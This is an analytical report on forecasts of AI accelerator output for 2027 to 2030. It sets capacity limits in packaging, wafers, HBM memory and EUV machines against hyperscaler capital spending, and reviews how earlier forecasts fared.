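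The forecasts would still depend on each other without these overlaps, because the companies plan together. TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and with its customers' customers, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量*. It sends teams to the United States to check on the construction and power supply of data centres. Huang told analysts that Nvidia gave guidance a year ahead so that customers, shareholders and suppliers would have the same view. TSMC's capacity plans and Nvidia's guidance therefore reflect each other.

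Nvidia's guidance also doesn't show the difference between demand and supply. Customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of revenue, which at the same prices and product mix would raise the estimate for calendar 2027 from 9.6 million GPUs to about 11 million. The larger number is closer to a forecast of demand. Kress expects supply to limit sales until at least the end of fiscal 2028.

Some of the buyers' money depends on Nvidia as well. The company has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers and guarantees some of their data-centre costs. It expects about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028 to come from AI developers that it supports financially. If Nvidia withdrew that support, both its revenue and its customers' spending would fall.

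The memory makers' production plans and the cloud companies' budgets are probably the most independent pieces of evidence, because Samsung and SK Hynix decide how much HBM to make, while Microsoft and Amazon decide how much to spend. But the two are still linked, since memory makers also expand to fill Nvidia's orders, and cloud companies budget for the resulting memory prices.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If several forecasts have errors of the same typical size, the error of their average is

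error of the average = error of one forecast × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

where n is the number of forecasts and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Three unrelated forecasts, each uncertain by 4.5 million accelerators, would have an average uncertain by 2.6 million. With a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess but a plausible one, the average is uncertain by 4 million. Having three forecasts instead of one then narrows the range by only about a tenth.

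Averaging the two forecasts still somewhat reduces errors that affect only one method, such as a wrong package size or a wrong price, but it helps very little if the plans that the companies share change. If AI developers needed much less computing in mid-2027 than they expected, cloud companies would cut their budgets, Nvidia would miss its guidance, and TSMC would have idle packaging lines.

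## Where the forecasts for 2028 to 2030 disagree

Suppliers' plans, extended to 2030, allow for about 56 million AI accelerators that year, while analysts' forecasts of capital spending would pay for about 32 million. The two methods give forecasts within 10% of each other for 2027, so most of the gap comes from different growth rates after that. Chip and memory makers are expanding by 30% a year or more, but bank analysts expect growth in capital spending to slow to about 10%.

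| Accelerators, millions | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-based | 26 | 36 | 45 | 56 |
| Spending-based | 24 | 26 | 29 | 32 |

Both rows are in units of accelerators of the average size planned for 2027, and the second uses a constant average price of $25,000. The figures for 2029 and 2030 are extrapolations, because suppliers and buyers have published few plans that far ahead.

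### Packaging in 2028

TSMC should be able to process between 220,000 and 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2028. The higher figure comes from Taiwanese press reports relayed by TecnoAndroid and would be double the 130,000 expected at the end of 2026. The lower figure comes from the broker that expects 180,000 at the end of 2027 and, according to 聯合新聞網, a further increase of 40,000 in 2028.

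The table converts these rates into a year's supply in the same way as for 2027.

| Case | End of 2027, per month | End of 2028, per month | For accelerators sold in 2028 | Growth on 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 180,000 | 220,000 | 2.32 million | 46% |
| Middle | 200,000 | 260,000 | 2.65 million | 43% |
| High | 220,000 | 260,000 | 2.80 million | 39% |

In the middle case, year-end capacity grows by only 30% in 2028, but supply for the year grows by 43% because the capacity TSMC adds during 2027 is available for all of 2028.

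Other firms will add to this. DIGITIMES expects ASE to reach 45,000 wafers a month and Amkor 20,000 by the end of 2027, 聯合新聞網 reported. Even without further growth, their combined capacity would be 780,000 wafers in 2028. Server CPUs will probably use most of it. *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030* (Wang, 2026) reports that AMD raised its forecast for the 2030 server CPU market from over $120 billion to about $220 billion within three months.

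Intel's EMIB-T could matter more for accelerators. TecnoAndroid reports analysts' estimates that its capacity will be equivalent to 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. An average of 30,000 a month over 2028 would come to 360,000 wafers. DIGITIMES expects Google to start using EMIB-T for its TPUs only in the first half of 2028, so half that amount is a safer assumption.

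TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. The broker expects capacity of 20,000 to 30,000 a month but considers it too early to say whether production will start in 2028 or 2029. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier* reports that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects 2028, and that Nvidia's Feynman generation may be the first to use CoPoS. Even on Kuo's schedule, a new production line would add little to 2028 output. GlobalFoundries also has a $2 billion contract to make interposers for TSMC, which Tom's Hardware expects to ramp up in the first half of 2028, but this will not remove the other packaging steps.

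Subtracting 300,000 TSMC wafers for CPUs, switches and other chips, and adding 180,000 for EMIB, leaves 2.53 million wafers. At 2027's average of 14.5 accelerators per wafer, these would yield 36.7 million accelerators. Chinese factories would add 5.2 million if their output grew by 40%, for a total of about 42 million.

That total depends on package size. TSMC's largest interposer in volume production measures 5.5 reticles and holds 12 memory stacks. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* lists the next versions as a 14-reticle one with 20 stacks in 2028 and a larger one with 24 stacks in 2029. Only three 14-reticle packages fit on a wafer in straight rows and columns, but each holds around ten large computing dies, according to TrendForce, so the wafer carries about 30 dies. A wafer with 12 Rubin packages carries 24. Switching from Rubin to the 14-reticle package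 would cut the number of packages per wafer by three-quarters and raise the number of dies by about a quarter.

The change will probably be gradual. Nvidia's next step, Rubin Ultra, has four dies. If Nvidia used half its wafers for packages twice the size of a Rubin, the 2028 total would fall from 42 million to about 38 million.

### Logic wafers and memory in 2028

TSMC plans to expand its capacity for 2 nm and its successor A16 by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. DIGITIMES expects this capacity to be 180,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, so 70% growth would bring it to 306,000 a month at the end of 2028. UDN's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年* reports JP Morgan's forecast that TSMC will add 117,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual expansion. The two forecasts are consistent, since 2 nm and A16 would account for 126,000 of the 175,000 added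 in 2028 and leave 49,000 for other processes.

DIGITIMES's figures for TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm capacity add up to 437,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027. JP Morgan's additions would bring that to 612,000 a month at the end of 2028, and average capacity would be 39% higher in 2028 than in 2027. If accelerators kept the same share of wafers, there would be enough logic wafers for about 36.5 million accelerators in 2028, including Chinese ones.

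Accelerators could take a larger share of 3 nm and 2 nm wafers, but this is harder than before. On the 2027 estimates, they use roughly 2.2 million of about 4 million such wafers, or 54%. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in a March 2026 interview that there was little capacity left to take from phones and PCs. He also thinks TSMC prefers to supply makers of server CPUs, whose growth it considers steadier, before giving more wafers to makers of AI chips.

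Plans have changed considerably since June 2025, when the industry association SEMI (2025) expected world capacity for 7 nm and newer processes to grow by about 14% a year, to 1.4 million wafers a month in 2028. JP Morgan now expects TSMC alone to add an eighth of that total in a single year.

Memory is the least certain of the three inputs, because there are few supplier plans for HBM output in 2028. Patel traces the memory shortage to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and stopped building factories. They began again only after prices rose, and a memory factory takes about two years to build, so he expects little useful new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. SK Hynix and Micron have warned the shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*.

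If HBM output grows by 40% in 2028, slightly less than the 47% planned for 2027, it will be enough for 36 million accelerators. Growth of 30% would be enough for 33 million, and 50% for 39 million. All three figures assume that the amount of memory in each accelerator stays the same.

One reported contract implies a much larger HBM supply, but it is too uncertain to use in a forecast. More's *Nvidia stock could hit $500 by 2030* reports that Nvidia has secured $500 billion of HBM from SK Hynix. At the price TrendForce expects for 2027, $500 billion would buy about 17 billion gigabytes, enough for some 53 million Rubins and more than five times SK Hynix's planned output for that year, so the contract would have to run for many years. The reported value also exceeds the $390 billion of supply commitments of all kinds that Nvidia disclosed in October 2026, so the deal is either newer than that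 disclosure or not fully binding.

Memory and logic supply would each support about 36 million accelerators in 2028, and packaging capacity would support more. Institutional investors cited by TrendForce expected the packaging shortage to shrink from 20% of demand in mid-2026 to 10% by the end of that year. A reasonable range for 2028 is 30 to 42 million accelerators.

### How long new capacity takes to add

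Output in 2028 depends mostly on factories already under construction. Output in 2030 depends on decisions that companies will make in 2027 and 2028.

| Addition | Time needed | Effect if ordered in early 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging tools | 7–9 months or longer | Late 2027 |
| Lithography machine | More than a year, plus months to install | Second half of 2028 |
| Memory factory | About 2 years, plus production time | 2029 |
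| Logic factory | 2–3 years, plus production time | 2029 or 2030 |

The packaging figure is from Chen, and the factory times are from Patel. By comparison, Patel notes that Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Buyers can therefore change their plans much faster than chipmakers can.

Patel thinks clean rooms, the dust-free halls that hold a chip factory's machines, will be the main limit on output in 2026 and 2027. Chipmakers can't install new equipment without them. Some companies have found quicker ways to get space. Micron bought an existing factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, and TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production.

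聯合新聞網 reported in October that TSMC is building nearly 20 factories, 13 of them in Taiwan. The third Arizona factory should contribute in 2028 at the earliest. JP Morgan expects TSMC's capex to reach $90 billion in 2027 and $109 billion in 2028, compared with $60–64 billion in 2026.

Terafab, a $55 billion chip factory project that SpaceX and Tesla announced in 2026, could also add capacity, which the estimate for 2030 does not include. TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2026) lists it among the year's largest investments, and Elon Musk wants it to make a million wafers a month. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but doubts that he could develop a competitive manufacturing process quickly. TSMC has discussed working with Terafab on the condition that TSMC runs the factory, which would make the project more plausible.

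### The argument that lithography machines become the limit

Patel expects the limit to move to extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines by 2028 or 2029. These machines print the finest circuit patterns on both logic and memory wafers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. His calculation starts with the wafers needed for a gigawatt of data centres filled with Rubin GPUs:

1. A gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of memory.
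2. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to around 2 million.
3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes around 590,000 passes a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5 per gigawatt.
5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. Adding ASML's expected shipments gives about 700 by the end of 2030.

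The ceiling is then

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year

At 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU, 200 gigawatts can power 80 million Rubins. One gigawatt can power 400,000, which works out to about 7.3 Rubins per 3 nm wafer. As a rough check on the earlier figures, this is close to the 6.4 implied by SemiAnalysis's comparison with smartphone chips.

ASML has raised its production plans since March. Jacob's *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* reports that it aims to ship about 85 of its standard EUV machines in 2027, 30% more than in 2026. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that it plans capacity for 110 in 2028 and may add about a dozen more. If shipments stayed at 110 a year, chipmakers would have about 755 machines at the end of 2030, 8% more than Patel's estimate of about 700. But machines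 delivered during 2030 would work for only part of that year, so the average number in use during 2030 would still be close to 700.

Patel acknowledges that reaching 200 gigawatts would require using every EUV machine for AI chips. At his ratios, the 2027 forecast equals about 43 gigawatts outside China, which would occupy 150 machines, or 39% of the average number available that year. The capacity-based forecast for 2030 equals about 92 gigawatts and would occupy 46% of the machines. If AI's share stayed at 39%, EUV capacity would allow only 49 million accelerators instead of 56 million. The machines are therefore a serious limit on growth, but the forecast requires only a slightly larger share of them for AI.

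Buyers would run out of money well before output reached 200 gigawatts a year. At Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $10 trillion a year, more than twice even Nvidia's forecast for data-centre spending in 2030.

### Objections to the EUV argument

Evidence about ASML supports part of Patel's case. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, acknowledged in October 2026 that supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Han Dieperink, an investment manager whose firm owns ASML shares, told Reuters that the company had become the bottleneck. Some customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

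The disagreement is over how fast ASML can respond. Patel thinks suppliers of parts such as Zeiss's mirrors would struggle to expand, because they employ small numbers of highly specialised workers. Fouquet told investors that Zeiss and the rest of the supply chain were not the limiting factor. ASML is trying to cut the time it takes to build and test a machine from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. If floor space limits production, ASML could then build about 40% more machines in the same space. ASML expects to complete the first phase of a new campus only in 2029, so machines built there will have little effect on chips sold in 2030.

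Upgrades can also let existing machines process more wafers, though Patel leaves such improvements out of his calculation for simplicity. NDTV Profit's *ASML Bottleneck* reports that ASML is considering upgrades to machines already in use, along with faster new models. Samsung and TSMC plan to begin mass production on more advanced machines, called high-NA, by 2028. They and Intel have agreed on a technical change that could raise output on those machines by 40%, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). If upgrades and new models raised average output per machine by 20%, Patel's ceiling would rise from 200 to 240 gigawatts.

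Chipmakers may limit expansion before ASML does. Bits&Chips notes that chipmakers have been through several booms and busts and may be choosing to expand cautiously. Musk has complained that Samsung, TSMC and Micron are comfortable growing much more slowly than he wants. Jacobs writes in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* that customers also have to build clean rooms and secure electricity before they can use the machines.

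Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, raised a different objection when he suggested making AI chips on older 7 nm lines, which don't need EUV. Dylan Patel replied that this could happen if computing became valuable enough, but that the performance gap with newer chips would be far larger than the gap in raw speed. AI models run across many chips, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. He puts Blackwell's advantage over Hopper at about 20 times on some models, far more than the difference in raw speed. Older lines are therefore more likely to add some low-performance accelerators than to replace 3 nm production.

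Memory makers may eventually need less EUV too. They hope to stack memory cells vertically by around the end of the decade, which would produce more bits per EUV pass, but they would first have to refit their factories. The change is unlikely to affect 2030 output much.

### Capital spending after 2027

Analysts disagree about the level of capex in 2028 but agree that growth will slow sharply.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 | Growth in 2028 |
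|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 7% |
| Goldman Sachs | about $1.25 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 12% |
| ICICI Bank Research | $1.07 trillion | $1.18 trillion | 11% |

UBS's figures, reported in Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*, cover AI spending and include neoclouds. Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* gives Goldman's growth rates and its 2028 total, which together imply the 2027 figure. ICICI counts Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It expects almost no growth between 2029 and 2030, from $1.17 trillion to $1.21 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out*.

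Reports of Morgan Stanley's forecast disagree about which year it covers. The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley retains USD 3.4 trillion AI spending forecast* gives hyperscaler capex of $1.6 trillion in 2028 and $1.8 trillion in 2029. Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) dates the $1.6 trillion to 2027, for eight companies. A 2027 date would put Morgan Stanley slightly above TrendForce's forecast for nine companies that year, while a 2028 date would imply almost no growth from TrendForce's 2027 figure. In either case, Morgan Stanley's forecast grows 12.5% the following year.

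According to 聯合新聞網, Oracle expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and to fall in fiscal 2029, when it wants to pay for growth without outside finance. Fiscal 2029 begins in June 2028.

The spending-based row at the start of this comparison assumes growth of 10% a year from TrendForce's $920 billion of AI server revenue in 2027. For 2030, the calculation is

$920 billion × 1.10³ × 0.65 ÷ $25,000 ≈ 32 million accelerators

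Applying ICICI's growth rates instead gives only 27 million.

Sellers' plans for 2028 are hard to fit into these budgets. Broadcom reportedly projects that its AI revenue will double from $115 billion in 2027 to $230 billion in 2028. If the nine cloud companies raised their capex by 12%, they would spend about $184 billion more, and Broadcom's increase alone would equal more than 60% of that. Some of Broadcom's customers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are not among the nine. Both forecasts can be right only if such customers provide much of the growth, or if chips make up a much larger share of capex.

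Construction delays could also move spending between years. After the US midterm elections, Morgan Stanley moved 20% of the data-centre capacity it had forecast for 2028 into 2029, because new state administrations may set extra requirements for developers, particularly in Texas and Ohio. Its revised forecast is that world data-centre capacity will grow by 9% in 2028 and 20% in 2029. Factories could keep making accelerators during a delay, but buyers would have less reason to take delivery.

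### How much buyers can finance

Analysts expect slower growth largely because the cloud companies are running out of their own cash. Free cash flow, the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capex, was negative at both Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. LaC News24 reported that Bank of America estimates a shortfall of about $163 billion for the hyperscalers in 2027.

According to ICICI, the five largest American cloud companies spent 45% of their operating cash flow on capex between 2022 and 2025. It expects them to spend 90% in 2026 and 104% in 2027. ICICI forecasts capex of $1.07 trillion in 2027, which implies operating cash flow of about $1.03 trillion.

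Suppose cash flow then grew by 15% a year, to $1.56 trillion in 2030. If the companies spent the $1.21 trillion that ICICI forecasts for capex that year, they would have about $350 billion left. If they increased capex by a third every year instead, they would spend about $2.5 trillion in 2030 and have to raise nearly $1 trillion that year from lenders and shareholders.

That would be very large even for the American bond market. ICICI estimates that AI companies of all kinds will issue $489–570 billion of debt in 2026, more than the US Treasury's net long-term borrowing of $424 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs expects borrowing by big technology companies to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. In October 2026, the cost of insuring against defaults in the American technology sector reached a record.

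Another estimate of the shortfall appears out of date. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than they generate in cash. If the period starts in 2026, when the four companies expect to spend about $730 billion, their capex would have to fall to an average of $535 billion a year in 2027 and 2028. The forecast probably leaves out part of their capex or uses older plans.

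Borrowing can continue if the investments pay off. Morgan Stanley estimates a return of more than 30% on capital invested in AI, though it expects lenders to become more selective about neoclouds and new data centres. Goldman calculates that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers to earn strong returns. UBS would reconsider its forecast if AI developers' revenue slowed, cloud companies had idle capacity, or more efficient algorithms sharply reduced the computing that AI needs.

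Neoclouds have the weakest finances but account for only about 8% of UBS's estimate of AI capex. If they stopped buying, capex would fall by roughly as much as UBS expects it to grow in 2028. A change of plan at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX would matter far more, because together they account for 80%.

### Sellers' forecasts for 2030

Chip sellers expect much larger markets than the analysts' budgets suggest. Huang still expects data-centre capex to reach $3–4 trillion a year by 2030, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Just Reaffirmed His Jaw-Dropping Projection for 2030* (2026). In July 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, forecast that the market for computing hardware would grow from $365 billion in 2025 to $2 trillion in 2030, including about $1.4 trillion of AI accelerators, according to Business Standard's *AMD sees compute market zooming to $2 trn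 by 2030*. Two months later, AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, gave a figure of $2–3 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Spikes 6%*.

In May 2026, TSMC forecast that sales of all chips would exceed $1.5 trillion in 2030. It expected AI and high-performance computing to account for about 55%, or $825 billion, according to Taipei Times. Su's figures for accelerators and server CPUs alone total at least $1.6 trillion, more than the minimum TSMC forecast for all chips. TechInsights expects the whole chip market to pass $2 trillion in 2027.

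Higher memory prices probably explain much of the difference between the TSMC and TechInsights forecasts. TSMC expected the market to pass $1 trillion in 2026, so reaching $1.5 trillion in 2030 requires growth of only about 11% a year. TechInsights expects sales to double in one year, which factories could not achieve just by making more chips. The forecasts also define the market differently. AMD may count complete systems, and totals for the chip market can count HBM twice, once when the memory maker sells it and again in the price of the accelerator.

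Converted at the same prices and shares as the 2027 forecast, the figures for 2030 give very different numbers of accelerators.

| Forecast for 2030 | Amount | Accelerators, millions |
|---|---|---|
| ICICI, capex of five companies | $1.21 trillion | 27 |
| TSMC, AI and high-performance chips | $825 billion | at most 33 |
| Nvidia, data-centre capex | $3–4 trillion | 37–50 |
| AMD, AI accelerators | $1.4 trillion | 56 |

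The TSMC calculation divides the whole amount by $25,000 per accelerator, although part of that amount pays for CPUs and other chips. If AMD's figure covers complete servers, it corresponds to 36 million accelerators instead of 56 million. The ICICI figure comes from applying the growth in those companies' capex to the world total for 2027.

Nvidia and AMD gain from encouraging investors and suppliers to expect a large market, so their forecasts deserve some scepticism. But the two companies know more than bank analysts about customers' plans. Their forecasts are most useful for estimating how much it would cost to buy everything the factories could make.

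Forecasts stated in gigawatts also differ. The consultancy Bain expects companies to add at least 150 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, at a cost of $5–6.5 trillion. The capacity-based forecast implies enough chips for about 270 gigawatts outside China between 2027 and 2030. Bain's cost works out to $33–43 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $60 billion that Huang gives as the current cost. At $60 billion per gigawatt, Bain's budget would pay for 83 to 108 gigawatts.

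### How sensitive the 2030 estimates are

For 2030, the capacity-based forecast assumes that supplies of packaging, logic wafers and HBM each grow by an average of 30% a year from 2027. That average combines growth of about 40% in 2028, which the published plans support, with an assumed 25% in both 2029 and 2030. HBM remains the smallest of the three inputs, followed closely by logic wafers. The table changes one assumption at a time.

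| Change | Capacity-based, millions | Spending-based, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 56 | 32 |
| Capacity grows by 20% a year instead of 30% | 44 | 32 |
| Capacity grows by 40% a year | 71 | 32 |
| Accelerators get 45% of advanced wafers instead of 54% | 49 | 32 |
| Accelerators get 65% of advanced wafers | 56 | 32 |
| Each accelerator has 50% more HBM | 40 | 27 |
| Each accelerator has 20% less HBM | 58 | 34 |
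| Average price of $20,000 instead of $25,000 | 56 | 40 |
| Average price of $35,000 | 56 | 23 |
| Capex does not grow after 2027 | 56 | 24 |
| Capex grows by 20% a year instead of 10% | 56 | 41 |

The growth rate affects the capacity-based forecast most, because any error in the rate compounds over three years. At SEMI's older rate of 14% a year, output in 2030 would be only 38 million.

HBM per accelerator matters almost as much, but mainly if it rises. Using 50% more memory in each accelerator would reduce the total by 16 million. Using 20% less would raise the total only to 58 million, because logic wafers would then be the limit. Allocating more wafers to accelerators wouldn't raise the total in the central case, because memory would still be the limit.

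An increase in HBM per accelerator is also the most likely of these changes. TSMC's plans already include packages with 20 and 24 memory stacks, although designers will use them only for some products. If average memory did rise by half, each accelerator would probably be more powerful, so computing capacity would fall proportionally less than the number of accelerators, which would drop from 56 million to 40 million.

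The spending-based forecast depends about equally on the accelerator price and capex growth. HBM affects the forecast through that price, because 50% more memory would add about $4,400 to the cost of an average accelerator at TrendForce's 2027 prices. The table assumes that sellers raise prices by only that amount. If they kept their usual profit margins on the extra memory, the forecast would fall further.

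### What would bring the forecasts together

The two central cases for 2030 would meet if any one of three things changed enough:

- **More spending:** AI server revenue would have to grow by about 33% a year after 2027, more than three times the rate analysts expect for capex. The nine cloud companies would then spend about $3.6 trillion in 2030 if they kept the same share of the market.
- **Lower prices:** the average accelerator would have to cost about $14,000 instead of $25,000.
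- **Slower expansion:** suppliers would have to increase capacity by only about 7% a year.

Each change is extreme, so a mixture is more likely. Falling memory prices could close about a third of the gap. If HBM returned to its 2026 price, an average accelerator would cost roughly $4,800 less to make. If sellers passed on that saving, the price would fall close to $20,000 and the spending-based forecast would rise to 40 million. Memory prices may well fall once new factories open, though SK Hynix and Micron expect the shortage to last.

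If sellers are right about demand, buyers would instead want more accelerators than chipmakers could supply. Suppose accelerators made up 70% of the $3 trillion market at the top of Hu's range, and capacity grew by only 20% a year. Buyers would have $2.1 trillion to spend on 44 million accelerators, or about $47,000 each. Prices would rise first, because factories take two to three years to build. Higher prices would then encourage chipmakers to expand, or lead some buyers to cut their plans.

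If the analysts are right, the assumption most likely to change is how much capacity will expand. Most of the capacity for 2030 doesn't exist yet, and memory makers have stopped building before when prices fell. Jefferies analyst Janardan Menon attributes the fall in ASML's valuation mainly to doubts about the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029. Nick Rossolillo, an investor in ASML, thinks its orders may dip in those years, once customers have completed several new factories.

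For 2028, the capacity-based forecast deserves more weight, since chipmakers have already begun most of the expansion it depends on. If buyers want fewer accelerators than the factories can make, suppliers are more likely to cut prices than to leave all the new capacity idle. For 2030, ASML's orders for lithography machines to be delivered in 2029 would be better evidence than extending today's growth rates further, because chipmakers have to order the machines more than a year in advance.

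## How earlier forecasts of both kinds turned out

Forecasters have underestimated spending on AI hardware far more than the amount of hardware. Between October 2025 and October 2026, TrendForce raised its forecast of the largest cloud companies' 2026 capex by 84%, from $520 billion to $957 billion, but raised its forecast of 2026 AI server shipments by only about 10%. Capacity-based forecasts have usually been too low as well, and their worst mistake was misjudging which input would run short.

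### How to score a forecast

Before comparing a forecast with the outcome, fix its date, its unit and the group of companies or products it counts. Then

error = latest figure ÷ forecast − 1

Comparing growth forecasts requires converting the rates to ratios. If a forecast rises from 24% growth to 106%, the expected level rises from 1.24 to 2.06 times the previous year's, an increase of 66%.

In October 2025, TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) predicted that shipments of custom chips would surpass those of GPUs by 2026. Three months later, TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) gave custom chips only 27.8% of that year's AI servers. DIGITIMES, which counts accelerators instead of servers, put their share at about 46%. The prediction was wrong by either count. However, TrendForce may have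 meant that shipments of custom chips would grow faster than those of GPUs, which it still expected in January.

Since 2026 isn't over, most of the forecasts below can only be compared with the latest estimates. These estimates can contain the same errors as the forecasts, especially when the same firm made both.

### Cloud spending and server shipments in 2026

TrendForce has published the most complete series of forecasts, starting with *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025). The last column gives TrendForce's most recent shipment forecast as of each date.

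| Date of forecast | Companies | Capex in 2026 | Capex growth | Growth in AI server shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | over $520 billion | 24% | over 20% |
| November 2025 | 8 | over $600 billion | 40% | over 20% |
| February 2026 | 8 | over $710 billion | 61% | over 28% |
| May 2026 | 9 | about $830 billion | 79% | over 28% |
| August 2026 | 9 | over $887 billion | about 90% | nearly 31% |
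| October 2026 | 9 | over $957 billion | 106% | 32.2% |

TrendForce added ByteDance to its group of cloud providers in May. Dividing each 2026 total by its growth ratio gives 2025 capex of $441 billion for TrendForce's *Top Eight CSPs’ CapEx to Surpass $710B in 2026* (2026) and $464 billion for the May forecast. If the extra $23 billion is ByteDance's and grows at the group's average rate, the company accounts for about $41 billion of the 2026 total, or a third of the increase in the May forecast.

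Comparing growth rates mostly avoids this problem. Expected capex rose by 66% over the year, while expected shipments rose from 20% to 32.2% above the 2025 level.

The increases after May are less convincing than the earlier ones because they don't come from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. TrendForce's May figures for those four total about $740 billion, slightly more than the companies expected in October. If the comparison stops in May, expected capex still rises by 44% and expected shipments by only 7%.

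Server shipments are also an imperfect measure of accelerator output because the number of accelerators per server can change. The 2026 growth breakdown uses an assumed 21% increase in accelerators per AI server over 2025. With that increase, 32% more servers means about 60% more accelerators. Readers can't tell from TrendForce's shipment forecasts whether its expectations for accelerators rose faster than those for servers.

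Forecasts of shipments and spending for 2025 moved in opposite directions. In October, TrendForce cut its estimate of growth in AI server shipments to about 24%, because of limits on H20 sales to China and small delays to the B300. A week later, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) raised the forecast of capex growth from 61% to 65%. AI server revenue was on course to rise by 48%, or about 19% per server, mainly because buyers were moving to complete Blackwell racks. Spending was therefore growing faster than shipments before the memory shortage became severe.

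Wall Street has missed by more. In August 2026, Barron’s (2026) compared analysts' latest capex estimates for fiscal 2027 with their first ones.

| Company | Increase in consensus capex estimate for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |
| Average | 183% |

The average increase over the past decade was 33%. The 183% is a simple average, so Oracle counts as much as Amazon, and the first estimates were older than TrendForce's. Still, the estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion, so a spending-based forecast built on the first number would have used just over a quarter of the budget analysts now expect.

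A Dell'Oro analyst quoted by IEEE ComSoc said buyers may have brought purchases forward to avoid price rises later in 2026. If some of that spending would otherwise have come after 2026, forecasts for 2026 would look worse than they were, and growth in 2027 would be measured from an inflated base.

### Packaging capacity and TSMC's AI revenue

Estimates of CoWoS capacity have risen too, though less steadily. All the figures below are in wafers per month.

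| Date of estimate | Origin | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | TSMC's growth plan, extrapolated | 87,000 | |
| February 2026 | Taiwanese broker | 140,000 | 170,000 |
| June 2026 | Taiwanese broker | | 180,000 |
| Second half of 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 130,000 | 200,000 |
| Second half of 2026 | DIGITIMES | | 220,000 |
| Second half of 2026 | Tom's Hardware, industry estimates | 106,000 | 227,000 |

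The first row starts from the 33,000–35,000 wafers a month that analysts expected for the end of 2024 and applies the 60% annual growth that TSMC then planned. Capacity has exceeded that path by more each year. Compared with later estimates, the path was about 10% too low for the end of 2024 and 29% too low for the end of 2025. The latest figure for the end of 2026 is 49% above it.

TSMC beat its plan partly by spending more. UDN's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期* reports that TSMC raised packaging's share of its capex from about 10% to 20% in 2026. Total capex also rose, from around $40 billion to over $60 billion, so spending on packaging roughly tripled.

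Estimates for the end of 2026 stopped rising once the date was less than a year away, when there was little time left to order and install more tools. Some later estimates are below the broker's 140,000. For the end of 2027, the increase from 170,000 to 220,000 mostly reflects a change of forecaster. Only the broker's revision, from 170,000 to 180,000, clearly comes from a single source, and 聯合新聞網 attributes it to strong demand for TPUs and Amazon's chips.

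An older forecast of TSMC's revenue was much too low. *TSMC’s Revenue Could Sit At $160 Billion Soon, Says Analyst* (Saleem, 2025) reported a model by Charles Shi of the investment bank Needham.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's AI revenue | 26 | 33 | 46 | 90 |
| TSMC's total revenue | 114 | 130 | 160 | |
| TSMC's capex | 40 | 45 | 50 | |

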